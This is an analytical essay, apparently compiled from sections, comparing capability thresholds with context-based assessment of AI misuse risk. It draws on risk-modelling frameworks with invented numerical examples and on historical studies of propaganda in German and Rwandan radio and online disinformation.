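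The engineers' method requires knowing what the system is for. McDermid and colleagues admit that even a car's electric motor is hard to analyse before anyone knows how many motors the car will have and which wheels they will drive. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses. A hospital that buys such a model can still prepare a safety case for its own wards, but someone who uses the model for phishing will not, so the method suits accidents better than misuse. McDermid and colleagues look for ways to connect the two approaches and do not propose dropping capability tests.

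Even a careful assessment of the setting can miss the motives of the organisation in charge. Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models* that a technically sound recommender system can spread misinformation because the platform earns its money from attention. He would ask what an organisation's incentives reward, whether it is equipped to manage failures, whether people can challenge its decisions, and whether anyone monitors for new problems after launch. He objects that the EU's AI Act puts a multinational with lawyers and auditors in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with an off-the-shelf tool.

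These are sensible questions, but Terren's examples support them only weakly. One of his two main examples is the harm done by social media, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who share his general outlook, describe the research on it as inconclusive and contested. The other is a hiring tool that marked down applicants from women's colleges because it had learned from biased decisions. Anyone could find that fault by testing the tool alone with pairs of applications that differ only in the college listed. The fault is stronger evidence that the technical standards were too narrow than that the employer's incentives were bad.

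Floods of public comments are a much harder problem for model testing. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), assumes that models are aligned and studies threats to a society's ability to work out what it wants and act on it through accountable institutions. In one example, a citizen uses AI to generate thousands of comments on a proposed regulation. Each comment is coherent and breaks none of the developer's rules, but the agency cannot read them all, so it must either make commenting harder or stop engaging properly. Activists did something similar without AI after the 2020 US election, when they sent so many records requests that officials in places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections.

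Suppose an agency can read 10,000 comments and receives 8,000, all genuine, so staff read every one. If a lobbyist then adds 92,000 generated comments and staff read 10,000 at random, they will see only about 800 of the genuine ones. Inspecting individual comments would not reveal this loss, which depends on how much the agency can read and whether it checks who is writing. Model capability still matters because the model has to make each comment different; staff could easily discard 92,000 copies of the same letter.

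Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rely mostly on argument and scattered examples, and they acknowledge that population-level studies are lacking. They propose testing public channels under heavy load, much as engineers test a website. They also want each major institution to adopt "Institutional Safety Levels", which tie AI capabilities to required procedures. If a court moved from using AI for internal research memos to using it for sentencing recommendations, it would have to tell the people affected, keep records of the AI's reasoning and have a human approve the result. They call these levels capability thresholds, but in the court example a change in use triggers the extra procedures, and the same model could do both jobs.

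### Three strengths of the claim

Critics of model-centred safety can be making any of at least three claims, and people often treat evidence for a modest claim as if it supported a bolder one.

Almost everyone accepts the weak claim that a model's surroundings affect how much harm it does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is firmly capability-centred, holding that more capable systems create larger risks, but it also traces some risks to the way AI becomes part of social, economic and political systems. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all give some weight to access or usage.

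The middle claim is that differences in surroundings explain most of the differences in harm. Terren comes close to it when he locates much of the risk in the "deployment ecosystem", as do Narayanan and Kapoor when they write that safety depends "to a large extent" on context. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make a similar claim about one kind of harm, damage to institutions. Testing the middle claim would require comparing the same model in different settings and different models in the same setting. The care-home robot is a comparison of the first kind, but these writers offer almost none of the second. They therefore show that surroundings can matter a great deal, but not that surroundings matter more than capability.

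Few of the leading critics fully accept the strong claim that developers and lawmakers should abandon capability thresholds. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an early essay in the spirit of that claim, warned against centralising power in the name of safety and favoured open models and the regulation of high-risk applications. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the claim. In 2024 they called a proposed computing-power threshold of 10²⁶ operations rather arbitrary, and their 2025 essay rejects licences to build models and approves of regulators who focus on use. They also oppose most limits on who may have a model. But they want capability tests as an early warning, and by 2026 they could see value in voluntary tests before release. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose new thresholds of their own.

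The middle claim also does not imply the strong one. Even if the surrounding infrastructure explained most past losses from phishing, a government might still want a trigger tied to a new model capability that had not yet caused harm.

### O'Keefe's reply and what survives

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, answered the original essay within two months. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), he agrees with a number of its points but argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the wider system or the place of use. He adds that finding the best place takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either the model or its surroundings are unhelpful. In a comment under the essay, a law teacher makes the related objection that governments regulate the safety of planes and medicines themselves, even though people can misuse them.

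O'Keefe's reply weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's title more than their argument, because they had already granted exceptions and said that alignment was not useless. The comparison with planes is also inexact, because aircraft certification mostly protects passengers in ordinary use, while the essay is mainly about misuse. But the response to the attacks of September 2001 changed both the plane and its surroundings. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors and airports tightened their screening, and neither measure made the other pointless.

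The phishing argument is persuasive where honest and harmful requests look alike and honest ones are common, but less so where a developer can supply the missing context by checking who is asking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how OpenAI did this in 2026 for a model that could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, a task estimated to take an expert 20 hours. The company set the model to refuse worrying hacking requests from ordinary users but allow them from people it had vetted. The model still has no information about what a vetted user does with the answer, but its response can now depend on whether the request comes from a stranger or a known security engineer.

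If the phishing argument is right, it gives developers another reason to test capability. When refusals cannot separate attackers from honest users, releasing a model gives its abilities to both. The developer's most important remaining decision is then who gets access, and that decision has to account for what the model can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that someone else will soon release an equally capable model. An analysis in Lawfare partly supports them. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 appeared in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and independent testers found it competitive on structured security tasks. But it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills covered by OpenAI's Critical threshold. Leading developers can therefore stay ahead for longer on the most dangerous tasks than on routine ones.

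How much a few months' delay in releasing a model helps depends on what defenders do in that time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers using a new model would cost hospitals $100 million a month until the hospitals finished six months of repairs. If the repairs start when the model is released, the hospitals lose $600 million. If the developer withholds the model for the first three months of repairs, they lose $300 million. But if the hospitals don't start repairs until the release, they still lose $600 million, only three months later.

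## The case for assessing both together, and how it is done

In the hospital example, the losses depended on the model, on when attackers could get it and on how far repairs had progressed. Supporters of joint assessment think most severe risks are like this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". On this view, a better score on a hacking test makes harm more likely only if someone wants to use the ability, can reach a target and gets past its defences.

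The Chinese developer Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI have adopted this view in a joint framework for models with published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) bases its judgements of the likelihood and severity of harm on what a model can do, the setting in which people deploy it, who might misuse it and how resilient society is. Few people on either side of the dispute would object to these factors, but it is much harder to turn them into a procedure that produces an answer.

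### What the model adds, and for whom

The simplest procedure needs no numbers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of a model with published weights. Assessors take one kind of misuse at a time and:

1. name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources;
2. describe how much of this harm already happens without open models;
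3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open models add harm which those defences would not stop;
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to fake sexual images of real people. Such images were not new, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But users could adapt open models to depict a particular person, the models ran on an ordinary laptop, and there were already real victims. Withdrawing the models was not feasible, though platforms could remove the images and crack down on versions built to make them. They therefore judged the added risk to be considerable. They judged it to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because defenders had better access to their own systems, as with fuzzers, and nobody had shown that criminals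 were using open models for this purpose.

The low rating depended on an assumption, recorded under the sixth step, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption now looks doubtful. *Open-weight models*, published in October 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test of Z.AI's model GLM 5.3. Researchers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, it turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Users cannot install a fix that has not shipped, so defenders' better access to their own systems does not help them during that gap. The 2024 rating needs redoing, and because the assumption was written down, assessors can see what to recheck.

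Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out some of these steps. They also say that deciding whether to release a model takes more than the steps, which provide no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness and cover only threats that someone has already thought of.

The first step is to name the attackers, and this choice can change the whole result. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes measuring a particular actor's distance to harm, meaning what the actor still lacks before an attack becomes feasible. Every actor starts with some of the necessary money, skills, materials and contacts, and AI can supply some of what is missing.

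An attack might require money, materials, a laboratory, expert knowledge and a means of delivery. If a model supplies the knowledge, a novice with only money still lacks materials, a laboratory and a means of delivery, and so cannot attack, but an organisation that lacked only the knowledge now has everything it needs. CSIS makes the same point about nuclear weapons. An explanation of uranium enrichment is little use to someone without centrifuges, but a state that already has nuclear scientists and facilities might gain from technical help.

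CSIS therefore wants evaluators to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model, and to record which obstacle the model weakens, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the ability also helps defenders. This is a good way to plan a test, but rungs are not equal units of distance. Two missing rungs may be harder to acquire than four others, and an actor who has every rung may not want to attack. Counting rungs can therefore rank actors roughly, but it cannot give the probability of an attack.

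### Measuring a society's defences

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* lists indicators for comparing countries' defences in three categories: vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. For cyberattack, vulnerability might include how heavily a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity might include the number of security professionals and how quickly organisations install software fixes, and adaptive capacity might include training programmes and security standards. For biological attack, the indicators include hospital beds, stocks of medicines and rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Assessors fill in the list from statistics, questionnaires or expert opinion, and can then give the country a score or a label such as "high readiness".

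A developer could use the result before release, for example by making a model refuse more hacking requests where defences are weak. Doing this country by country is difficult because an attacker in a well-defended country can use the model against a hospital in a poorly defended one. The developer would need to consider the defences of every possible target, not only those in the user's country.

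A trial on Australia showed that the indicators are hard to interpret. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Yet an international health security index ranked its healthcare capacity fifth in the world. The United Nations' telecommunications agency put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. About 30% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyberattack, against an OECD average of about 20%, which could reflect weaker defences or better detection. Because the trial had no direct count of security professionals, it used the number of software developers on the website GitHub. One entry is a B minus that the AI model Claude gave the national plan for chemical and biological incidents when grading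 it against a NATO standard.

The trial's researchers had not defined adequate resilience or collected figures from other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough. They found no cybersecurity index with usable detail and did not attempt an overall score. Their firmest conclusions were that Australia might improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of chemical and biological purchases, and its government's cybersecurity. These conclusions could help an Australian minister set a budget, but they would not help a developer decide whether to release a model.

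Infrastructure can still be measured. The 15% figure is informative because it counts organisations that lack specific protections, whereas the top-tier ranking combines many things into one label. Someone assessing the risk of a particular attack can often find out how many targets still have the relevant flaw, or how long they take to notice an intruder. A country's overall resilience to AI is much harder to measure. Even good data on defences may not predict how well they would work, because current efforts to build resilience to AI are "uneven and largely untested", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

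The same categories can describe a company's effect on society. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted them for firms that deploy AI agents and applied them to Microsoft's public documents. They count a product's reach as a contribution to vulnerability, since a failure would affect more of the people who depend on it. Tools that let customers quickly spot a failure add to coping capacity, and limits on use in critical areas add to adaptive capacity. They also warn that talk of resilience can become an excuse for passing responsibility to the people who have to live with the technology.

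### From a test score to expected losses

Quantitative risk models connect a capability score to data about the outside world. In a method that Malcolm Murray and colleagues published in 2025, assessors first choose a few representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. They break each scenario down into how often someone attempts the attack, the chance of success at each step, and the damage a successful attack would do. They use records of past attacks to estimate these numbers for a world without the model. Experts then look at the model's test results and estimate how far it would change each number. Because the experts disagree, assessors represent each estimate as a range. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of likely yearly losses.

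The same test score can mean different risks in two countries, as an invented example shows. A model scores 60% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and attackers without it score 20%. For now, assume that both rates hold outside the test. In both countries, criminals attack hospitals 1,000 times a year.

| | Fast-patching country | Slow-patching country |
|---|---|---|
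| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacker can exploit the flaw, without the model | 20% | 20% |
| Attacker can exploit the flaw, with the model | 60% | 60% |
| Hospital still has the flaw | 10% | 50% |
| Intruder escapes detection | 20% | 60% |
| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | $4 million |
| Yearly loss without the model | $4 million | $240 million |
| Yearly loss with the model | $12 million | $720 million |
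| Added loss | $8 million | $480 million |

The model triples losses in both countries, but it adds 60 times as much in losses in the country that patches slowly. Reporting only the threefold increase would hide this difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

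The example treats the number of attempts as fixed, but a real estimate would not. In a companion study that applies the method to cyberattacks, Barrett and colleagues estimate how AI affects the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, their chance of success at each step, and the damage. They found increases across the types of attack they modelled, in some scenarios because AI gave attackers new abilities, and in others because it let them work faster or brought in less skilled people.

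A Bayesian network is an alternative for cases where the factors influence one another. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. Hospitals that install fixes quickly probably also watch their networks closely, and a network can include that connection. It also lets assessors update an estimate when new evidence arrives. Say they put the chance that a model gives criminals substantial help at 10%. They expect a team of testers to break into a practice network 80% of the time if it does, and 20% of the time if it does not. If the testers succeed, the chance rises to about 31%:

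0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

Jackson and colleagues describe a network of this kind for deciding whether a cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold, with defences included among the causes. However, the tables grow quickly, and an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰). Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poor at representing attackers and defenders who keep changing tactics in response to each other.

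### Whether anyone can trust the numbers

The weakest part of the two-country example is the assumption that attackers would succeed as often in real life as in the test. If their true success rate with the AI model were 25%, the added loss in the slow-patching country would be $60 million, an eighth of the original figure. Jackson and colleagues regard tests as better evidence that an ability exists than of how often people will use it successfully. Experts have to estimate that rate, so a risk model of this kind may rest on opinion at the step that connects the test to the harm.

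Suitable experts are scarce, because they need to know both the field, such as hacking, and how AI is changing it. The workshop's participants considered using skilled general forecasters instead, but it is unclear how well they would judge such technical questions. Murray's team and Barrett's also experimented with using AI models as simulated experts. Some studies have found that these broadly agree with human experts, but their estimates vary from model to model and are skewed towards situations common in the models' training data. Using an AI system to estimate the danger from systems like itself also risks circularity.

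Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past events, as an insurer can with a flood model, because the catastrophes have not happened and the model is meant to help prevent them. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, damage estimates differ between sources, and records rarely include whether the attacker used AI. Attacks without AI will also become harder to find for comparison as AI becomes a normal part of hacking.

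The workshop's partial remedy was to check individual steps. Researchers can give some novices but not others access to a model and compare how many in each group complete a hacking task. They can also vary each estimate to see which ones change the answer. In the two-country example, halving the loss per attack would halve the added loss, but the slow-patching country would still be at much greater risk.

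Assuming independence can also badly distort the risk estimate. Suppose an attack has five steps and experts give a new model a 50% chance of being good enough for each. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can do all five is about 3% (0.5⁵). But AI abilities tend to improve together. If a model good enough for one step is always good enough for the rest, the chance is 50%. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence anyway, because estimating the connections between factors takes so much extra data. Ten factors, for example, form 45 pairs.

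Assessors also cannot model every possible attack, so an estimate that adds up a few scenarios is likely to be too low. Many workshop participants saw current estimates as lower limits. A lower limit is acceptable for comparing precautions, but not for declaring an AI model safe. The workshop favoured building several risk models on different assumptions. If their estimates of dollar losses differ but faster patching ranks above staff training in all of them, a government has a good reason to start with patching.

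### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Joint assessment can be used to set capability thresholds rather than replace them, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes. The first step is to decide how much risk is acceptable, expressed as the likelihood and severity of harm. The second is to build a risk model that connects capabilities to that harm. The capability threshold is then set at the level where the risk model shows that risk would exceed the limit. In day-to-day decisions, staff need only test whether a new model has reached that threshold.

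Suppose that regulators in the two-country example allow a new model to add at most $100 million a year to losses in either country. In the slow-patching country, each percentage point on the test adds $12 million, so the capability threshold is about 28%, a little above the 20% that attackers already manage. The fast-patching country needs no threshold, because even a perfect score would add only $16 million. The threshold also depends on what defenders do. If the slow-patching country reduced the share of hospitals with the flaw from 50% to 10%, the model that scores 60% would add $96 million, just under the limit.

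Thresholds set without this kind of calculation may be too strict. According to the proposal, AI companies in 2024 mostly considered whether an ability could cause a disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was. Estimates built from a few scenarios may instead make thresholds too lenient.

Choosing the limit is partly a moral decision, and other industries have made very different choices. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Moving baselines are also a problem, because each company could excuse its own release by pointing to the others. If a competitor's model had already raised attackers' success rate to 55%, a new model that raised it to 60% would add only $60 million in the slow-patching country and stay within the limit.

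A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low risk estimate. One suggested safeguard is to divide the path to harm into steps and have a separate group assess each one, so that no group estimates the total risk. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set those capability thresholds.

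### Using the time before a capability spreads

In the slow-patching country, repairing the hospitals may be the quickest way to reduce the added loss. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls measures like this "adaptation", meaning changes that reduce the harm from an ability without limiting the ability or who has it. The paper traces harm through five stages: the development of an AI system, its spread, its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Developers and regulators can act at the first two stages, and the rest of society can act at the later ones.

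For example, a company worried about AI-written phishing emails can hide its employees' contact details, which makes the attack harder to attempt (avoidance). It can train staff and restrict access to sensitive files, so fewer attempts succeed (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so a thief gains less from a successful attack (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues want societies to identify risks, choose responses, and check whether those responses worked, in a continuous cycle. They define resilience as the capacity to carry out that cycle.

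Their main argument for adaptation is that limits on capability stop working as costs fall. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* makes a similar argument with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons, in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

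Toner proposes instead using what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability in a leading model and its general availability. During that time, governments know what criminals will soon be able to do and can help power companies and hospitals improve their security, build up stocks of protective equipment and plan for recovery. She thinks delaying the public release of new abilities or forecasting them earlier could lengthen the buffer.

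The buffer is now short. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, the average gap since January was four months. Suppose the slow-patching country takes a year, working at a steady pace, to reduce the share of hospitals with the flaw from 50% to 10%. After six months, the share would be 30%. If the ability then became available to everyone, the model would add losses at a rate of $288 million a year, compared with $480 million without the repairs and $96 million once the year's work was finished.

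Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and she thinks the outlook is poor if several threats arrive within a few years. She limits her argument to human misuse and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Whether the assessment can be ready before release

Developers make release decisions quickly. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the model's Critical rating, while the Australian trial relied partly on health data from 2021. An assessment that began only when a new model was ready would probably be too late.

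But most of the work does not depend on the new model. In the two-country example, assessors could measure patching, detection and the cost of an attack months in advance, leaving only the test score to add. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a record of the assumptions behind each estimate and revising the risk model when one of them fails, or when a significantly more capable AI model appears. Someone would have to pay for this upkeep, and workshop participants thought the field already lacked resources. The information is also divided. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers and weak points, so neither can easily complete the assessment alone. (Who should have the duty to do so is a separate question.)

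Some facts emerge only after release, such as how many people use a model for hacking. Zanotti and colleagues suggest releasing a model to a small group first, so that the developer can update the risk estimate before admitting more people. Developers cannot limit access this way once they publish a model's weights, so Tse and colleagues want capability tests to trigger precautions earlier for open-weight models, leaving a larger margin for what assessors could not find out.

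Preparation works best when a new model is a modest improvement on the last. If experts estimated how attackers would use a model that scored 60%, they could probably extend the estimate to 65%. A model that found a new way to attack would need a new scenario, with new steps and new estimates from the same scarce experts. Until they finished, the developer would have to wait or decide mainly on the capability results.

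## What happened when the same techniques met different media

People invented stories about politicians long before AI, using similar techniques in very different media. Media history therefore offers a test of the middle claim, that differences in surroundings explain most of the differences in harm. If a made-up scandal did little damage in one decade and much more in another, better lying is probably not the reason. But decades differ in many ways besides media, so the comparison needs care.

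### Online rumours in 1996 and 2016

In *How Digital Disinformation Turned Dangerous*, Karpf (2020) compares the false stories that spread online about Bill Clinton during his 1996 presidential campaign with those about Hillary Clinton during hers in 2016. He begins with a January 1997 Wired article, which described a new kind of rumour that "looks and sounds like news" and travelled through web links, email chains and discussion groups. The article could almost be about 2016, but Karpf argues that a rumour in 1996 had few ways to reach anyone who was not already looking for it.

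Someone with a rumour to spread had three main options. They could email it to friends and hope that the friends forwarded it, but forwarding a message to 100 people took some effort, and recipients could see who had sent it and discount the story if the sender was known for believing in conspiracies. They could put it on a website, but search engines were so poor that few people would come across it by chance. People with websites tried to attract more visitors by linking to one another's sites and filling their pages with words that people might search for. Or they could post the rumour in a chatroom, but the small group there had gathered to discuss something else and could move elsewhere.

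By 2016, one click on a social network could put a story in front of everyone the user knew. Readers also had fewer clues about where it came from. The owners of NewYorkTimesPolitics.com copied the look of the New York Times and filled the site with plagiarised articles. Owners of sites like this bought cheap Facebook advertisements to get their stories into more people's feeds. Staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran large numbers of fake American profiles, some of them partly automated, to share stories and attack authors in comment threads.

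Newsrooms had changed too, and were spreading some rumours they would once have stopped. In 1996, journalists treated online conspiracy theories much like tabloid gossip and did not yet use clicks to decide what was newsworthy. By 2016, they followed trending topics, so the popularity of a false story could itself become news. Television and newspapers then carried the story to people who had never seen the original post.

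Pro-Trump websites also made money for their owners. Boris, a young man in the Macedonian town of Veles, earned nearly $16,000 from two of them between August and November 2016, about 43 months' pay at the average Macedonian salary of $371 a month. Site owners like him paid Facebook to promote a scandalous headline, people clicked on it and shared it, and Google paid the owners for the advertisements that each visitor saw. The owners said they had no particular wish to help Trump, but stories attacking Clinton drew more traffic.

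After the election, Google barred the fake news sites from its advertising programme, and the Macedonian industry disappeared. This is the best evidence in Karpf's chapter, because months rather than decades separate the boom from the collapse. The people of Veles could still write the same stories, and Facebook users could still share them, but the writers had lost their main source of income. In the harm formula, Google reduced the number of attempts rather than the reach of each one. However, the election had just ended, so demand for scandals about Clinton had presumably fallen anyway, which may have contributed to the collapse.

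Two other episodes do not have this problem. In 2011, Google changed its search rankings and sharply reduced the business of "content farms", which mass-produced cheap articles. Later, Facebook introduced its own video feature and penalised sites that linked to videos elsewhere. Upworthy, a site that specialised in shareable headlines about social causes, immediately lost about two thirds of its monthly visitors, even though its staff were no worse at writing headlines than before.

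But Upworthy's loss of audience does not measure harm. Karpf thinks online disinformation had little direct effect on how people voted in 2016. He cites a review of field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, whose best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Macedonian teenagers probably cannot change votes if well-funded professionals can't.

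Karpf worries more about politicians, who see falsehoods spread unpunished and conclude that voters are not paying attention and that they can lie without penalty. This is plausible but much harder to measure. It is also only partly about the internet. Karpf calls media technology "more of an ensemble cast member than a headlining star" and traces the decline in political standards to at least the early 1990s, when few Americans were online.

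### Cables, news agencies and a German media empire

Google and Facebook were not the first companies to control a route that most news had to take. Tworek (2020), in *Policy Lessons from Five Historical Patterns in Information Manipulation*, calls such routes bottlenecks and follows them back to the undersea telegraph cables of the nineteenth century. (They are chokepoints in the flow of news, and not necessarily the step that most limits harm.)

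When the First World War began, one of Britain's first acts was to cut the telegraph cables that connected Germany to the world. Between May 1915 and April 1917, the German navy cut every cable that started in Britain, except those across the Atlantic. German crews sometimes sent false electrical signals about where the break was to slow repairs. A propagandist's skill makes no difference on a route where the cable is cut, because no telegram gets through. This is the reverse of the forger whose pictures convince no one, however many people see them.

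Most control over news was less complete. Telegrams and foreign correspondents were so expensive that only a few news agencies could afford to gather news from around the world. In 1926, 90% of German newspapers had no correspondent abroad or even in Berlin, and got all their national and international news from agencies and similar services.

The industrialist Alfred Hugenberg used this dependence for political ends. He bought a large publishing house in 1916, founded an advertising agency in 1917, owned several paper companies, and in 1927 bought UFA, a film company that made cinema newsreels. His news agency, Telegraph Union, lost money, but his other businesses covered the losses. When inflation and the rising price of paper hurt small newspapers, his companies offered them subsidies on condition that they subscribed to the agency. As a result, many papers that considered themselves nonpartisan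 printed nationalist news, often without realising it.

Hugenberg had enormous reach, but his party's share of the vote fell from 14% in 1928 to 7% in 1933. Tworek argues that his companies still did damage by dividing the country's news and unintentionally preparing the ground for the Nazis. That may be right, but a claim about the whole political climate is much harder to check than an election result. The historian Bernhard Fulda studied a German town whose only newspaper was right-wing. The paper told readers how to vote in a referendum in the mid-1920s, but most of them voted the other way.

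Officials who tried to protect democracy by restricting the press also had little success. Between 1930 and 1932, they banned newspaper editions 284 times, including 99 bans on Nazi papers. The Prussian interior ministry also stopped supplying official news to three of Hugenberg's papers, hoping readers would switch to others. Tworek finds no measurable effect on readership. With radio, the officials' precautions made things worse. They increased state supervision of programmes to keep extremists off the air, which let the Nazis take over the programmes much faster once they controlled the state in 1933.

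### The same transmitters under two governments

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses two sudden changes in what German stations broadcast to study what happened when control of the radio changed but the medium stayed much the same. Until 1929, the stations offered mostly music, culture and education. The government then added political news slanted in its own favour and refused airtime to the Nazis and Communists. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis controlled the radio and used it heavily in the campaign for the March election, about five weeks later.

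Adena and colleagues compared places with good and poor reception. They predicted the signal in each place from the location and power of the transmitters, and also had figures for how many households subscribed to radio between 1931 and 1933. A simple comparison would be misleading, because places with good reception could differ in wealth or religion. They therefore looked at how the Nazi vote changed over time within each place, which removes any difference that stayed constant. They also checked outcomes from before the political broadcasts began and found no effect of radio on them. From these comparisons, they estimated how the Nazis would have done without it:

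| Election | Political content of radio | Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Pro-government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Pro-Nazi | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio reduced the Nazi vote share by about four percentage points in 1930 and raised it by about three in 1933. The number of Germans who could receive broadcasts barely changed between December 1932 and February 1933, but radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed. Measuring a medium's reach is therefore little help in assessing its effect without knowing who controls it.

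Radio gave the Nazis limited help in 1933, accounting for about a quarter of the 10.8 points they gained between the elections of November 1932 and March 1933. They were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings. They had already become the largest party while the government kept them off the air, with their vote rising from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932.

Adena and colleagues then studied the years of dictatorship, when election results were no longer informative. They counted anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Radio propaganda increased both overall, and increased them most in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which they identified partly from massacres of Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In places with a sizable Jewish community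 and no such history, it reduced both. The average harm per person reached can therefore change with the audience, and can even be negative, so a platform that doubles a message's reach does not necessarily double its harm.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized control of Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Militias carried out much of the violence, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary people also took part. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsis. An international court later convicted its founders of inciting genocide, but the verdict did not settle how much of the killing would have happened without the broadcasts.

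Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate the effect of RTLM's broadcasts on violence. RTLM's founders had probably placed their transmitters where they expected a sympathetic audience, so areas with good reception might have been more violent even without the broadcasts. But within a small area, a hill could block the signal to one village but not to its neighbour. He used software to predict reception in squares of 90 by 90 metres and calculated the share of each village's area that RTLM covered. He then compared villages in the same commune, a local administrative district, after adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. Most of the remaining difference in reception should depend on whether a hill blocked the signal.

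He measured violence by how many people local courts later prosecuted. His data covered 1,065 villages. Nationally, the courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 432,000 for less organised attacks. His estimates imply roughly this relationship between coverage and the number of people prosecuted:

prosecutions with coverage ÷ prosecutions without = e^(0.5 × share of village covered)

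Full coverage therefore raised prosecutions by about 65% (his estimates range from 62% to 69%). But very few villages had full coverage. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018), which reanalysed the data, reports average coverage of 19%. At that level, the formula gives an increase of about 10%.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide to the station, or 10% of the total. He estimated that RTLM added 6,000 people to militia violence in villages with reception and another 16,000 through its influence on neighbouring villages, though he found no such effect more than 10 kilometres away. This fits interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders who heard the broadcasts and then recruited others in person. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a government station with much less extreme programmes, had no detectable effect,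 which suggests that the message mattered and not just access to a radio.

Danning objects that reception is a poor stand-in for listening, which Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on. A map of reception could easily miss broadcasts that people heard away from home or secondhand. In Zambia and Kenya, people often carried radios to the fields or listened together, and some evidence suggests Rwandans had similar habits. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

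The objection makes the 10% figure less certain, but not necessarily too high. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the two groups of villages were more alike than they seemed, and the comparison would tend to understate the effect. The comparison would overstate the effect if terrain influenced violence in some other way. Danning suggests one way errors could become systematic. A government resettlement programme had encouraged people to live on hillsides or in valley bottoms, and the shape of the land may have affected both where they chose to live and the predicted signal.

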